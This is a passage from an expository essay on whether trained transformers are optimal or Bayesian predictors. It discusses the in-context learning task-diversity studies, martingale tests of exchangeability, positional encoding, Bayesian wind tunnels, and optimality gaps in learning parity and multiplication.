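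After 01, a new toss has just begun, so the next digit must be a 1. After 00, the two digits could be one complete toss or parts of two, and the best prediction gives another 0 a probability of two thirds. Averaged over all cases, the machine's lowest possible loss is 1.38 bits per toss, even though the window still covers the length of a whole toss and the sequence contains as much information as before. If the machine were also given whether the next digit was the first or second of its pair, its best loss would return to 1 bit per toss.

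Transformers trained on split symbols settled at a higher loss than transformers trained on whole ones, even with a window long enough to cover the same history. Fesharaki and colleagues observed this gap before developing the theory to explain it, so its existence does not test the theory. But the theory predicts the gap's exact size, which experimenters can check on new sources.

Grouping symbols into larger tokens has the opposite effect. When Fesharaki and colleagues gave the same architecture a larger vocabulary, it reached the lowest loss with fewer than twelve tokens in its window. In ordinary English text, a window of 128 tokens reliably covered about three to five times as many of the original symbols. A modeller who counts only tokens would therefore expect too little from the network. Counting only symbols could lead the modeller to expect too much if the network splits each symbol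 into several tokens.

These calculations give the lowest loss that any predictor with a given window can achieve, whatever its depth or width. A transformer might be unable to compute the best predictor, and Fesharaki and colleagues say that their theory doesn't show that training would find it. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) extends the theory to sources whose next symbol can depend on the whole past. It bounds the extra loss from seeing only the last *M* observations, rounded to a limited number of values. It assumes optimal training, so experimenters would still have to test whether real training comes close.

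## Constraints fitted after the fact: is in-context learning Bayesian?

A network's behaviour depends on its training tasks as well as its architecture. An experiment on how many different tasks a network needs led to a dispute, with researchers describing the same behaviour first as non-Bayesian and then as Bayesian.

### More tasks than the network memorises

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on noisy linear regression with eight inputs and up to sixteen examples per prompt. They drew a fixed number of coefficient sets in advance, each counting as one task, and reused them throughout training instead of giving every prompt new coefficients.

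This means two different answers can be right. In the earlier problem, the examples were (1, 2) and (2, 3), the new *x* was 3, and a Bayesian reasoner with a bell curve prior answered 4.0. If training had used only the coefficients 1 and −1, a reasoner who knew this would be practically certain after two examples that the coefficient was 1, and would answer 3.0. That answer is better on the training tasks, while 4.0 is better on new tasks drawn from the bell curve.

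With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the reasoner who knows the training tasks, and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, the method that gives 4.0, and eventually did almost as well on new tasks as any method could. But by then they had a higher error on the training tasks than the reasoner who knows them. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the networks had stopped using the prior that minimises the training loss.

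More training on the same tasks should push a network towards that prior. It did with up to 16,384 tasks, but with 32,768 or more, extra training made the network's answers more like those of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations: that the networks were undertrained, and that they stored the training tasks imprecisely. When they trained smaller networks for four times as long, the threshold for that size stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. To test the second explanation, they compared the networks with a reasoner whose prior blurs each training task into a small bell curve. The networks still did better on new tasks, even with the best possible blur for those tasks.

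It is unclear whether the networks performed as well as their size allowed. Storing 32,768 tasks takes 262,144 coefficients. The main network has about 1.6 million weights in its layers, which would allow about 22 bits per coefficient at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Storage alone therefore doesn't seem to rule out memorising. But the network must also use its eight layers to compare the examples with thousands of stored tasks, and its optimality gap is unknown because nobody has calculated the lowest training loss that a network of this size can reach.

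### Two predictors and a price on complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call this behaviour rational. They trained small transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on an urn task, in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. For each task they define two Bayesian predictors:

$$M(y) = \sum_{w\,\in\,\text{training tasks}} p(w \mid \text{examples})\,p(y \mid w), \qquad G(y) = \int p(w \mid \text{examples})\,p(y \mid w)\,dw$$

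The memorising predictor *M* assigns equal prior probability to every training task and zero to all other tasks. The generalising predictor *G* uses as its prior the whole distribution from which the experimenter drew the training tasks. In the regression example, *M* predicts 3.0 and *G* predicts 4.0.

Networks trained on few tasks soon came to resemble *M*, and those trained on many resembled *G*. Networks trained on an intermediate number resembled *G* early in training and *M* later, so they lost the ability to solve new tasks. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*.

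Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by treating training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\right)$$

- *N* is the number of training steps. The exponent 1 − $\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly than it would for an ideal learner, who would use every step in full.
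- $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training sequences minus the memorising predictor's. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because a large enough set of tasks resembles the whole distribution.
- $\gamma$ sets how much each unit of that difference counts.
- $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that carry out the two predictors. $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks, since the program has to contain them all.
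- $\beta$ sets how strongly the network disfavours a longer program.

The account then predicts that the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. The table gives an example with the answers 3.0 and 4.0 and invented constants ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L = 0.1$ and a complexity term of 20).

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log-odds | Weight on memorising | Predicted answer |
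|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | below 0.001 | 4.00 |
| 36,100 | 19 | −1 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 44,100 | 21 | 1 | 0.73 | 3.27 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | above 0.999 | 3.00 |

Early in training the complexity term is larger than the evidence term, so the network generalises. Later the evidence term becomes larger, and the network switches to memorising. Adding tasks delays this switch because it raises the complexity term and shrinks $\Delta L$. On this account, the networks of Raventós and colleagues kept generalising because training ended long before they would have switched.

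The formula fits very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on 72 maps, each showing the network's behaviour at many points in training across 11 runs with different numbers of tasks. The average R-squared was 0.97 in regression, the average agreement with the network was 92 per cent in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task.

### What the fit depends on

The formula does not include depth, width or numerical precision. Its two constraints, slow learning from evidence and a preference for simplicity, are tendencies of training. The preference for simplicity is a cost in the sense used earlier, and an engineer cannot read its size from the specification.

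Wurgaft and colleagues fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's outputs, so all three are free parameters. Each of the 72 maps has its own three values, which makes 216 fitted numbers in total. An earlier method would need far more, often over 900 for a single map, because it fits the weight on each predictor separately for every condition.

The Bayesian formula can't fit arbitrary behavior with its three constants, because its output must lie between two predictors that have no fitted quantities. But in most conditions the networks behave much like one predictor or the other, so a good part of the fit may come from choosing the right pair. Comparing the formula's fit with that of a cruder rule, which switches from *G* to *M* at a fitted boundary, would show how much the formula adds, much as the restrictiveness score does for theories of choice.

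The complexities $K_M$ and $K_G$ are harder to assess. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any stored data with four standard tools, and used the size of the smallest file. They fixed this procedure without reference to the network's answers, which counts in its favour. However, an operation that takes one short line of Python may be difficult for a transformer to learn.

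This mattered in three of the classification maps. The networks memorised small sets of tasks more readily than the formula predicted, although the two compressed files were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit by multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five in those three maps only. They report the change and describe it as a heuristic. It is also an *ad hoc* repair in Popper's sense, at least until someone applies the factor of five to the other maps or measures the difficulty of generalising in another way.

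They also had to decide when the formula starts to apply, because an untrained network resembles neither predictor. They excluded the part of training before a mixture of the two predictors described the network well enough, and they chose a stricter cut-off for regression than for the other tasks. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the conditions in which the account would fail.

### Evidence that the fit did not guarantee

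Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of task number and training time, and the formula also predicted the network's outputs on the other 20 per cent. This rules out simple overfitting, but the test is fairly weak if the held-out combinations are close to fitted ones from the same training run. Holding out every run above a certain number of tasks would be a harder test.

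Removing each constant in turn made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicts that memorising takes over much too fast, and without $\beta$, it penalises complexity far too heavily. The stricter account, in which the network learns fully from every step and complexity is penalised in full, is therefore wrong. Adding the two exponents makes it fit, as adding visual noise did for the ideal observer of white bars.

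The best evidence comes from predictions about the switch itself. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the training time at which the network should be halfway between the two predictors:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that this time grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In the table's example, doubling the complexity term moves the switch from 40,000 steps to 160,000. But doubling the number of tasks need not double the complexity term. If $\beta$ were 0.4, doubling the tasks would multiply the term by only about 1.3 and the time by about 1.7, which is less than proportional growth unless $\Delta L$ also fell. The formula allows either pattern, so the prediction of faster growth depends on the fitted constants and the measured losses.

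Once those values were set, the prediction could have failed, but it mostly held. Wurgaft and colleagues trained urn networks on up to 512 tasks, for as many as ten million steps, and the switch came disproportionately later as the number of tasks rose. The last two switches missed the predicted times because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implies.

For this experiment, the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate, which is the size of the changes that training makes to the weights. At a constant rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors, whereas the formula predicts that they will end up memorising completely. Lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted path. In regression, this worked when the rate rose for 500 steps before falling, but not when it rose for 5,000. The learning-rate schedule therefore affects the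 behaviour, but the formula has no term for it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to generalising. Their evidence is a *relative* distance, which compares how far the network is from each predictor. Suppose its distance from *G* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while its distance from *M* falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the predictors are 0.4 apart, the relative distance moves towards memorising, although the network is closer to *G* than before. This happened in their regression runs with many tasks. It doesn't contradict the results of Raventós and colleagues, who measured the distance from ridge regression alone. A regression network that eventually moved away from ridge regression above the threshold would refute the claim.

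The two groups also mean different things by "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues mean using the training tasks as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues say that researchers should ask under what assumptions a network is Bayesian, which resembles the reply Griffiths and colleagues gave to Bowers and Davis. But nearly every sensible rule is Bayesian under some assumptions, so the claim that the network is rational needs evidence for the particular penalty on complexity that makes it rational.

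### Forecasting the exponent

That evidence could come from how $\beta$ changes with width. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward blocks of their urn networks. The wider networks memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell, apparently exponentially. They suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less.

As it stands, the claim that larger models penalise complexity less is a description, because the exponent $\beta$ was fitted again at each width. If wider networks had memorised less, $\beta$ would presumably have risen, and someone could have said that larger models penalise complexity more. The regular fall in $\beta$ is still useful, because researchers can use it to predict $\beta$ at a width that nobody has fitted.

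The experiments used widths of 32, 256 and 512. Suppose $\beta$ were 0.60 at width 32 and 0.50 at width 256. These values are invented. An exponential curve through the two points gives 0.41 at width 512 and 0.27 at width 1,024, and a straight line gives 0.39 and 0.16. The researcher would then do the following:

1. Choose the curve, and fit it only to the two narrower networks.
2. Write down the forecast for $\beta$ at the larger widths, together with a rule for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, such as keeping them constant.
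3. Put these values into the formula to predict when each wider network will switch to memorising.
4. Train the wider networks and compare.

The second step has to cover all three constants, because a researcher could otherwise make up for a bad forecast of $\beta$ by refitting $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The last step should compare switching times instead of exponents, because an error that looks minor on a graph of $\beta$ can be easy to see in the network's behaviour. If the two programs are 100,000 and 5,000 bits long and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the small difference between the two forecasts for width 512 changes the predicted switching time by nearly 70 per cent.

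Raventós and colleagues found that longer vectors raised the number of tasks at which generalising took over in their small networks, but that lengthening the vectors further made no difference in their larger ones. They varied the vectors rather than the feed-forward blocks. If the effect of feed-forward width levels off in the same way, an exponential curve fitted to narrow networks will predict too much memorising in wide ones.

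Researchers could also fit fewer constants. In the derivation, $\alpha$ is the exponent with which the training loss falls over time, so they could estimate it from the loss curve and fit only $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### A test that holds for every prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoid the argument about which prior is right by testing with *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose order doesn't matter. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads are exchangeable, since heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the chance of heads.

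Call that chance $\theta$. A Bayesian who has seen *n* tosses works out the probability of heads on the next toss by averaging $\theta$ over the posterior, the updated probabilities of its possible values. Every later toss has the same chance $\theta$, so the same average applies to it too:

$$P(\text{toss } n{+}1 \text{ is heads} \mid \text{data}) = \int \theta\; p(\theta \mid \text{data})\,d\theta = P(\text{toss } n{+}k \text{ is heads} \mid \text{data})$$

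This is the *martingale property*. The prior affects the integral's value, but both probabilities equal the integral under any prior, so every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data must satisfy the property.

For example, a reasoner with a uniform prior who has seen three heads in four tosses gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next toss is a head, this rises to 5/7, and if it is a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3, so imagining the next toss gives the reasoner no new information about the one after it. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss, but 0.60 on average after generating some tosses of its own, no prior over $\theta$ can produce both probabilities.

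Falck and colleagues gave language models a sequence of observations, let them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages drifted. They compared the drift with its normal range for a Bayesian predictor. The choice of reference prior hardly changed this range; with 50 observed tosses, two very different priors gave ranges that differed by about 0.0001.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
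|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range, GPT-4 often outside it |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues deliberately kept most of the continuations short, because a model that usually treats the tosses as exchangeable might occasionally start doing something else. If the chance of this is 1 per cent per toss, it will happen in 22 per cent of continuations of 25 tosses and 63 per cent of continuations of 100. The violations on the bell-curve data are therefore stronger evidence than those on long runs of coin tosses.

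They also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more data. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They have done so for these models, all now several generations old, if "Bayesian" means exact inference about exchangeable data.

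A language model could still be a Bayesian reasoner about *text*. In ordinary documents, a run of digits may follow a pattern or stop being random, and a reasoner who allows for this need not satisfy the equation. A modeller who defends the Bayesian account this way has to specify which patterns the reasoner expects and how much drift they should cause.

A limit on memory can break the martingale property too. The one-toss machine gives heads a probability of 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. If it has just seen a head and generates one toss of its own, its average prediction for the toss after that is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, a fall from 0.67 to 0.56. This violates the property, yet no other program could do better with the same input. So the violations found by Falck and colleagues do not show that the language models were making poor use of limited resources. But the machine's limit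 also determines the size of its violation. Anyone who attributes a language model's violations to a limit should be able to calculate their size in a similar way.

### Is positional encoding a limit?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data. They propose to measure the effect of the departures by how much higher a model's next-token loss is than a Bayesian predictor's. After 256 binary symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the version with 14 billion.

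These extra losses are small, but this way of scoring penalizes modest errors only lightly. If the right probability is 0.67 and a model assigns 0.60, the extra loss is only 0.014 bits. The extra losses were also larger on a regression task in which the model predicts a digit, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost an extra 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simpler predictor that gives each symbol a probability proportional to how often it has appeared so far. After a few symbols, the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor. After 256 symbols the two predictors nearly coincide, so the models' good performance at that point is not evidence for one over the other. A slightly better version of the simpler predictor, which adds one to every count first, did about as well as their Bayesian reference. This is expected,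 because adding one amounts to assuming a uniform prior.

None of this conflicts with the violations that Falck and colleagues found, since a predictor can violate an exact equation with little loss of accuracy. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a Bayesian model can help researchers understand a system that only roughly approximates it, and that knowing where the system departs from the model can be valuable.

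Chlon and colleagues offer a cause for one kind of departure from Bayesian behavior. When they shuffled the examples in a prompt, the model's predictions changed, but the predictions of a Bayesian who regards the order as irrelevant would not. They attribute this to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about where each token stands. When they renumbered the tokens so that every example started at the same position, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, and the model's loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636.

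They then trained small transformers from scratch with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without an encoding, the order of the symbols made no difference, apart from rounding errors. This was certain before training, because the networks combined the symbols in a way that ignores order unless an encoding supplies it. The result shows that these networks need positional information to be sensitive to order, but not that an encoding forces them to be. The small networks that had an encoding varied very little when the order changed.

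Chlon and colleagues conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the failure. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. After the first layer, the vector at the third position already depends on which symbols came before it, so later layers can detect order even without an encoding.

If positional encoding were a limit on the network, we could derive the size of the order effects from it. An appendix makes a start. It assumes that order affects the prediction only through a particular average of the position signals, and shows that the variation between orderings can then be at most

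$$\frac{L\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{t-1}}$$

after *t* symbols, where $\sigma$ measures how much the position signals differ and *L* how steeply the prediction responds to them. Researchers can measure both in an open model. If they stay the same, going from 20 symbols to 40 should lower this ceiling by about 30 per cent. But it is only a ceiling, and a network that ignored order completely would also satisfy it. Chlon and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't assume this mechanism.

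The limit is therefore an added assumption, with a sketch of how someone might derive its effects. Positional encoding may not be a limit, because it gives a network more information, and the best network for exchangeable data could ignore it. A model trained on text benefits from using it, because word order matters in nearly all text. In a control task that Chlon and colleagues ran, where the first example mattered more than the others, renumbering the positions raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The order effects may thus come from the training data, in which case an account of them should start from how often order matters in text.

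### Priors that the experimenter sets

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training small networks on tasks whose prior they choose. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, a secret code gives each of 20 symbols a partner, with no two symbols sharing the same partner, and the network has to predict the partner of the next symbol. After the network has seen 17 pairs, three partners remain unused, and the Bayesian answer gives each a probability of one third. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible codes and every sequence uses a new one, so memorising codes doesn't help.

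A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the Bayesian probabilities almost perfectly. The average gap for new symbols was about 0.001 bits, on an information measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A similar transformer did even better at following a five-state hidden Markov model whose rules changed with every sequence. Agarwal and colleagues fitted nothing to the networks' answers, so the Bayesian probabilities are zero-parameter predictions, like those for the regression head.

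The experiments show that a transformer can learn to be very nearly Bayesian, which counts against any claim that the architecture prevents it. They don't settle the dispute about priors, because Raventós and colleagues found their surprising result by repeating a fixed set of tasks, and a model that gets a new task in every sequence has no such set to memorise. Agarwal and colleagues also limit their claim to tracking hidden states and eliminating hypotheses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) notes that there was no comparably controlled evidence on whether transformers choose correctly between classes of hypotheses, and sets up tasks where the right probability for each class is known exactly.

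Other architectures did worse in the wind tunnels. In a memory task with 16 pairs of symbols, a transformer recalled every partner, while an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, did no better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its design. But each pair carries 16 bits, so all 16 pairs need only 256 bits, and the LSTM's vectors of 128 numbers can hold far more, so its nominal storage doesn't explain the failure. A better explanation would have to show that no setting of the LSTM's weights does the task, or that training fails to find one.

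### Reading a prior from the network

Most of the studies in this dispute judge a network by its predictions, but different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.50, and so does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such beliefs by letting the network continue the sequence. The first person would generate a mixture of heads and tails, while the second would generate all heads or all tails.

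Their method has three steps:

1. Give the network a prompt and let it generate a long continuation.
2. Estimate the hidden quantity from the whole sequence, for instance as the share of heads or as the coefficients of a fitted line.
3. Repeat this many times and collect the estimates.

If the network behaves like a Bayesian, the spread of the estimates approximates its posterior, or its prior when the prompt is empty. Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. They recovered a nearly uniform prior and, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, a posterior close to the exact one.

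This lets a modeller test an account without fitting its prior to the answers it is supposed to explain. For example, a modeller might explain the answer of 4.4 in the regression problem by a prior variance of 2.2. They could instead estimate the variance from empty prompts and use it to predict the answer. The estimate would still come from the network's behaviour, but not from its answer to that problem.

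Aswadi and colleagues used the method to re-examine the dispute. They trained transformers on urns, regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before). In all three, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one as the number of tasks grew. With intermediate numbers of tasks, it moved first towards the generalising posterior and later towards the memorising one. Neither pattern is therefore just a product of comparing predictions. With urns and prompts of 16 symbols, the effect of the number of tasks appeared only in the posteriors.

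Aswadi and colleagues trained a regression network on eight tasks and tested it on a new one. The posterior they recovered matched neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so their account is untested on new tasks. The network may be doing something else on unfamiliar tasks, or the method for recovering the posterior may have failed. That method assumes that the sequences a network generates are exchangeable, or become so as they get longer, and Falck and colleagues found violations of this assumption in language models. Aswadi and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, and nobody has yet found a practical way to check the assumption for a trained transformer.

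## How a failed prediction can still be explained away

A prediction about a network depends on several assumptions together. Suppose the engineer predicts that the one-toss machine will answer 0.33 after a tail, but it answers 0.45. The prediction assumes that the machine is optimal and that the engineer did the algebra correctly. It also depends on assumptions about what the machine's input holds, which coins it trained on, and what training rewarded. The failed prediction shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician Willard Van Orman Quine.

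In *Closing the Loop*, Fleig-Goldstein lists thirteen possible sources of a mismatch between an optimal model and human behaviour. Only one is that people are not optimal. The others include bad data, imprecise priors, an imprecise utility function and an uncounted cost. With a small network, the experimenter set the prior, the goal and the hard limits, which rules out several of these explanations. But a modeller who wants to keep the claim of optimality can still use others, besides arguing that the usable limit is smaller than the stated one.

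### When training misses the optimum

The *parity* of a string of binary digits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so the output of a network that computes parity must depend on every digit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, and constructs one that does so with four layers and ordinary softmax attention. But training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

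The same percentage error can make odd and even counts harder to tell apart in longer strings. Suppose a network averages the digits to get the share of 1s, then multiplies by the string's length to recover the count. If the multiplier is 1 per cent too large, a count of 5 in a string of 10 becomes 5.05, which is still clearly closest to 5. A count of 50 in a string of 100 becomes 50.5, which is as close to 51 as it is to 50.

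In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove more generally that if a transformer computes parity and is wide enough for its depth, even tiny random changes to its weights will ruin its answers on long enough strings. They argue that this makes good weights hard to find, although their proof concerns the loss close to a solution and not the path training takes.

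Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 digits, with ten random starting points for each length. The longer the strings, the more a small change to the weights disturbed the networks that had learned parity. On three easier tasks, this sensitivity increased little with length. Parity was still learnable at these lengths, and Hahn and Rofin report 39 successful runs on strings of 25 digits. They discarded the runs that failed, which makes sense for studying solutions, but a test of whether trained networks are optimal needs to count the failures. When a network wrote down the parity so far after each digit, the problem almost disappeared, even for strings of about 300 digits.

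Multiplication is a clearer case, because researchers have found good weights for a network that fails under ordinary training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train a network with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers.

| Training | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | about 1% |
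| Written working, which the researchers gradually removed | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus a penalty for failing to track the running sum | 99% |

All three networks have to answer immediately when tested, without writing any working. The network trained only on questions and answers quickly learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle digits. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

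### Measuring the optimality gap

The optimality gap measures this kind of failure. It is the trained network's loss minus the lowest loss its architecture could reach. Researchers usually don't know that minimum, but they can bound it. It can't be higher than the loss of any weights that someone has found for the architecture, or lower than the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. If a trained network has a loss of 0.50, the best known weights have 0.40, and the ideal predictor has 0.35, the gap is between 0.10 and 0.15.

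A researcher can find good weights for comparison by building them by hand, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues did for parity, or by training the same architecture with another method, as Bai and colleagues did. Training from many random starting points, or seeds, is easier but less reliable. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on four-digit multiplication with three seeds, and it got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of answers right. The two weaker networks are therefore at least 9 and 11 percentage points below what their architecture can do.

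But runs with different seeds can also give the same result because training gets stuck in the same place every time. A researcher who used only the ordinary method on the two-layer network might have seen run after run stop at 1 per cent and concluded that the architecture could do no better.

For the smallest networks, algebra gives the exact lowest possible error. For the linear-attention head with 10 inputs and 20 examples, this minimum is 3.55, so a trained head with an error of 3.70 is 0.15 above it.

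### "Learnable" as one more limit

A modeller could accept that better weights exist and add another limit, claiming that the network is the best that gradient descent can learn. This is false for the two-layer multiplier, because gradient descent also found the weights that scored 99 and 100 per cent. The modeller would then have to claim that the network is the best that gradient descent can learn from questions and answers alone.

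Even that depends on how the experimenter writes the numbers. Satariyan and colleagues trained a network on questions and answers alone, and it reached 89 per cent with a space between digits and 1 per cent without. They had only one run without spaces, and the spaces may help partly by giving the network more positions to compute in. Still, to keep the extra limit, a modeller now has to include the number format in it. If the modeller keeps narrowing the limit until only the observed result satisfies it, every trained network counts as optimal, just as every person does under Fleig-Goldstein's definition of a constraint.

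Some limits on learning have better support, because theorists derived them without looking at the failures they explain. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the parity of a hidden subset of the digits in a string, where the subset grows in proportion to the string's length. Without supervision on the intermediate steps, no iterative method that uses a feasible number of examples and queries can do meaningfully better than guessing. If training reveals the steps and then removes them in stages, a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers can learn the parity of *k* hidden digits, so three layers are enough for eight digits. The examples contain enough information to find the hidden digits, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out, but extracting it is hard for the kind of algorithm that gradient training resembles.

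This theory explains why training fails, and a network that trained successfully under conditions where the theory predicts failure would count against it. But the theory can't be used to defend the claim that the network is the best its architecture allows. Biologists have had a similar dispute about constraints on development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, Gould and Lewontin treated these constraints as rivals to explanations by natural selection, while defenders of optimality models treat them as background that any such model assumes.

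An optimality explanation of a network can include the training method if the modeller counts it among the limits at the start and derives the best weights it can reach. But a modeller who adds the method only after a prediction fails has replaced the optimality explanation with a rival one.

The rival explanation, that training got stuck, needs evidence too, because it is as easy to assert as the claim that the network is optimal. Bai and colleagues looked for evidence inside the networks and found that they could read the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. They also almost eliminated the failure by rewarding a network for tracking that sum.

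### Redescribing the goal

The failed multiplier got about 1 per cent of whole answers right, but about 81 per cent of individual digits. A modeller could say its goal was to get individual digits right, not whole answers. This is partly correct, because training did score each digit separately. But the same architecture can get every digit right, so the network isn't optimal by that measure either.

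A modeller can also redescribe the training data. Multiplications with many carries are rare among randomly chosen numbers, so getting them wrong might be optimal for a network with limited capacity. But Satariyan and colleagues had made every number of carries common in training. The remaining errors were still concentrated in the two middle digits, where the carries are largest, and were almost always off by one. The rarity of multiplications with many carries is therefore unlikely to explain these errors.

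The experimenter can prevent most of this by writing down the training distribution and the full objective in advance, including any penalty on large weights. If someone later proposes that the network is optimal for a different mix of problems, the experimenter can train a new network on that mix and check whether it makes the same errors.

### Choosing the idealisation

Proofs about transformers simplify them, and the simplifications can change the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues review the results on parity, including their own.

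| Year | Assumptions | Layers needed for parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Each head attends to exactly one position | No fixed number is enough |
| 2022 | Softmax attention, with position signals that depend on the string's length | Two are enough |
| 2025 | Softmax attention, with position signals that don't depend on length, and every position sees the whole string | Three are enough |
| 2025 | Hard attention, and a rescaling step without the small constant that normally keeps it stable | Two are enough |
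| 2026 | Softmax attention, no rescaling step | Four are enough |

A modeller could cite the 2020 result to blame the architecture if a three-layer network failed at parity, or the 2022 result if it succeeded. Even the proof that one layer is too few applies only to standard layers, which use softmax. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer without softmax can learn to output a hidden parity in a single step.

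The modeller should choose the idealisation before training and check it against the real network. If hand-built weights from a proof still work in the experiment's code and number format, the modeller can't later explain a failed prediction by saying that the architecture couldn't implement the solution.

Wei (2026) redescribes the task in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Bai and colleagues had attributed the failure at multiplication to the middle digits' dependence on many distant digits. Wei argues that this dependence comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. Wei put the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. The network trained on numbers of up to six bits and made no errors in tests on 4,096-bit numbers.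 Small transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in training.

An optimality claim is about a particular architecture with a particular input. The grid is a different input, and it already contains the products of the digits. So even if Wei is right about multiplication, another network's success with a grid would not undo the refutation of a claim about a transformer that reads digits in a line.

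The modeller also chooses which strategies to compare. In the toy model of superposition, for example, "optimal" meant the best of three arrangements. If a trained network has a lower loss than the best strategy on the list, the list was incomplete and the predicted optimum was wrong. This is easy to check, and researchers should report the result whenever they derive an optimum by comparing strategies.

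### Several equally good solutions

An architecture can have more than one best setting of its weights. For example, swapping two attention heads in the same layer changes the weights without changing any output. Bai and colleagues found a less trivial difference between their two networks that learned to multiply. Both combine pairs of digits in the first layer and collect the results in the second, but the network trained with the extra penalty also has a head that attends to all the necessary digits at once.

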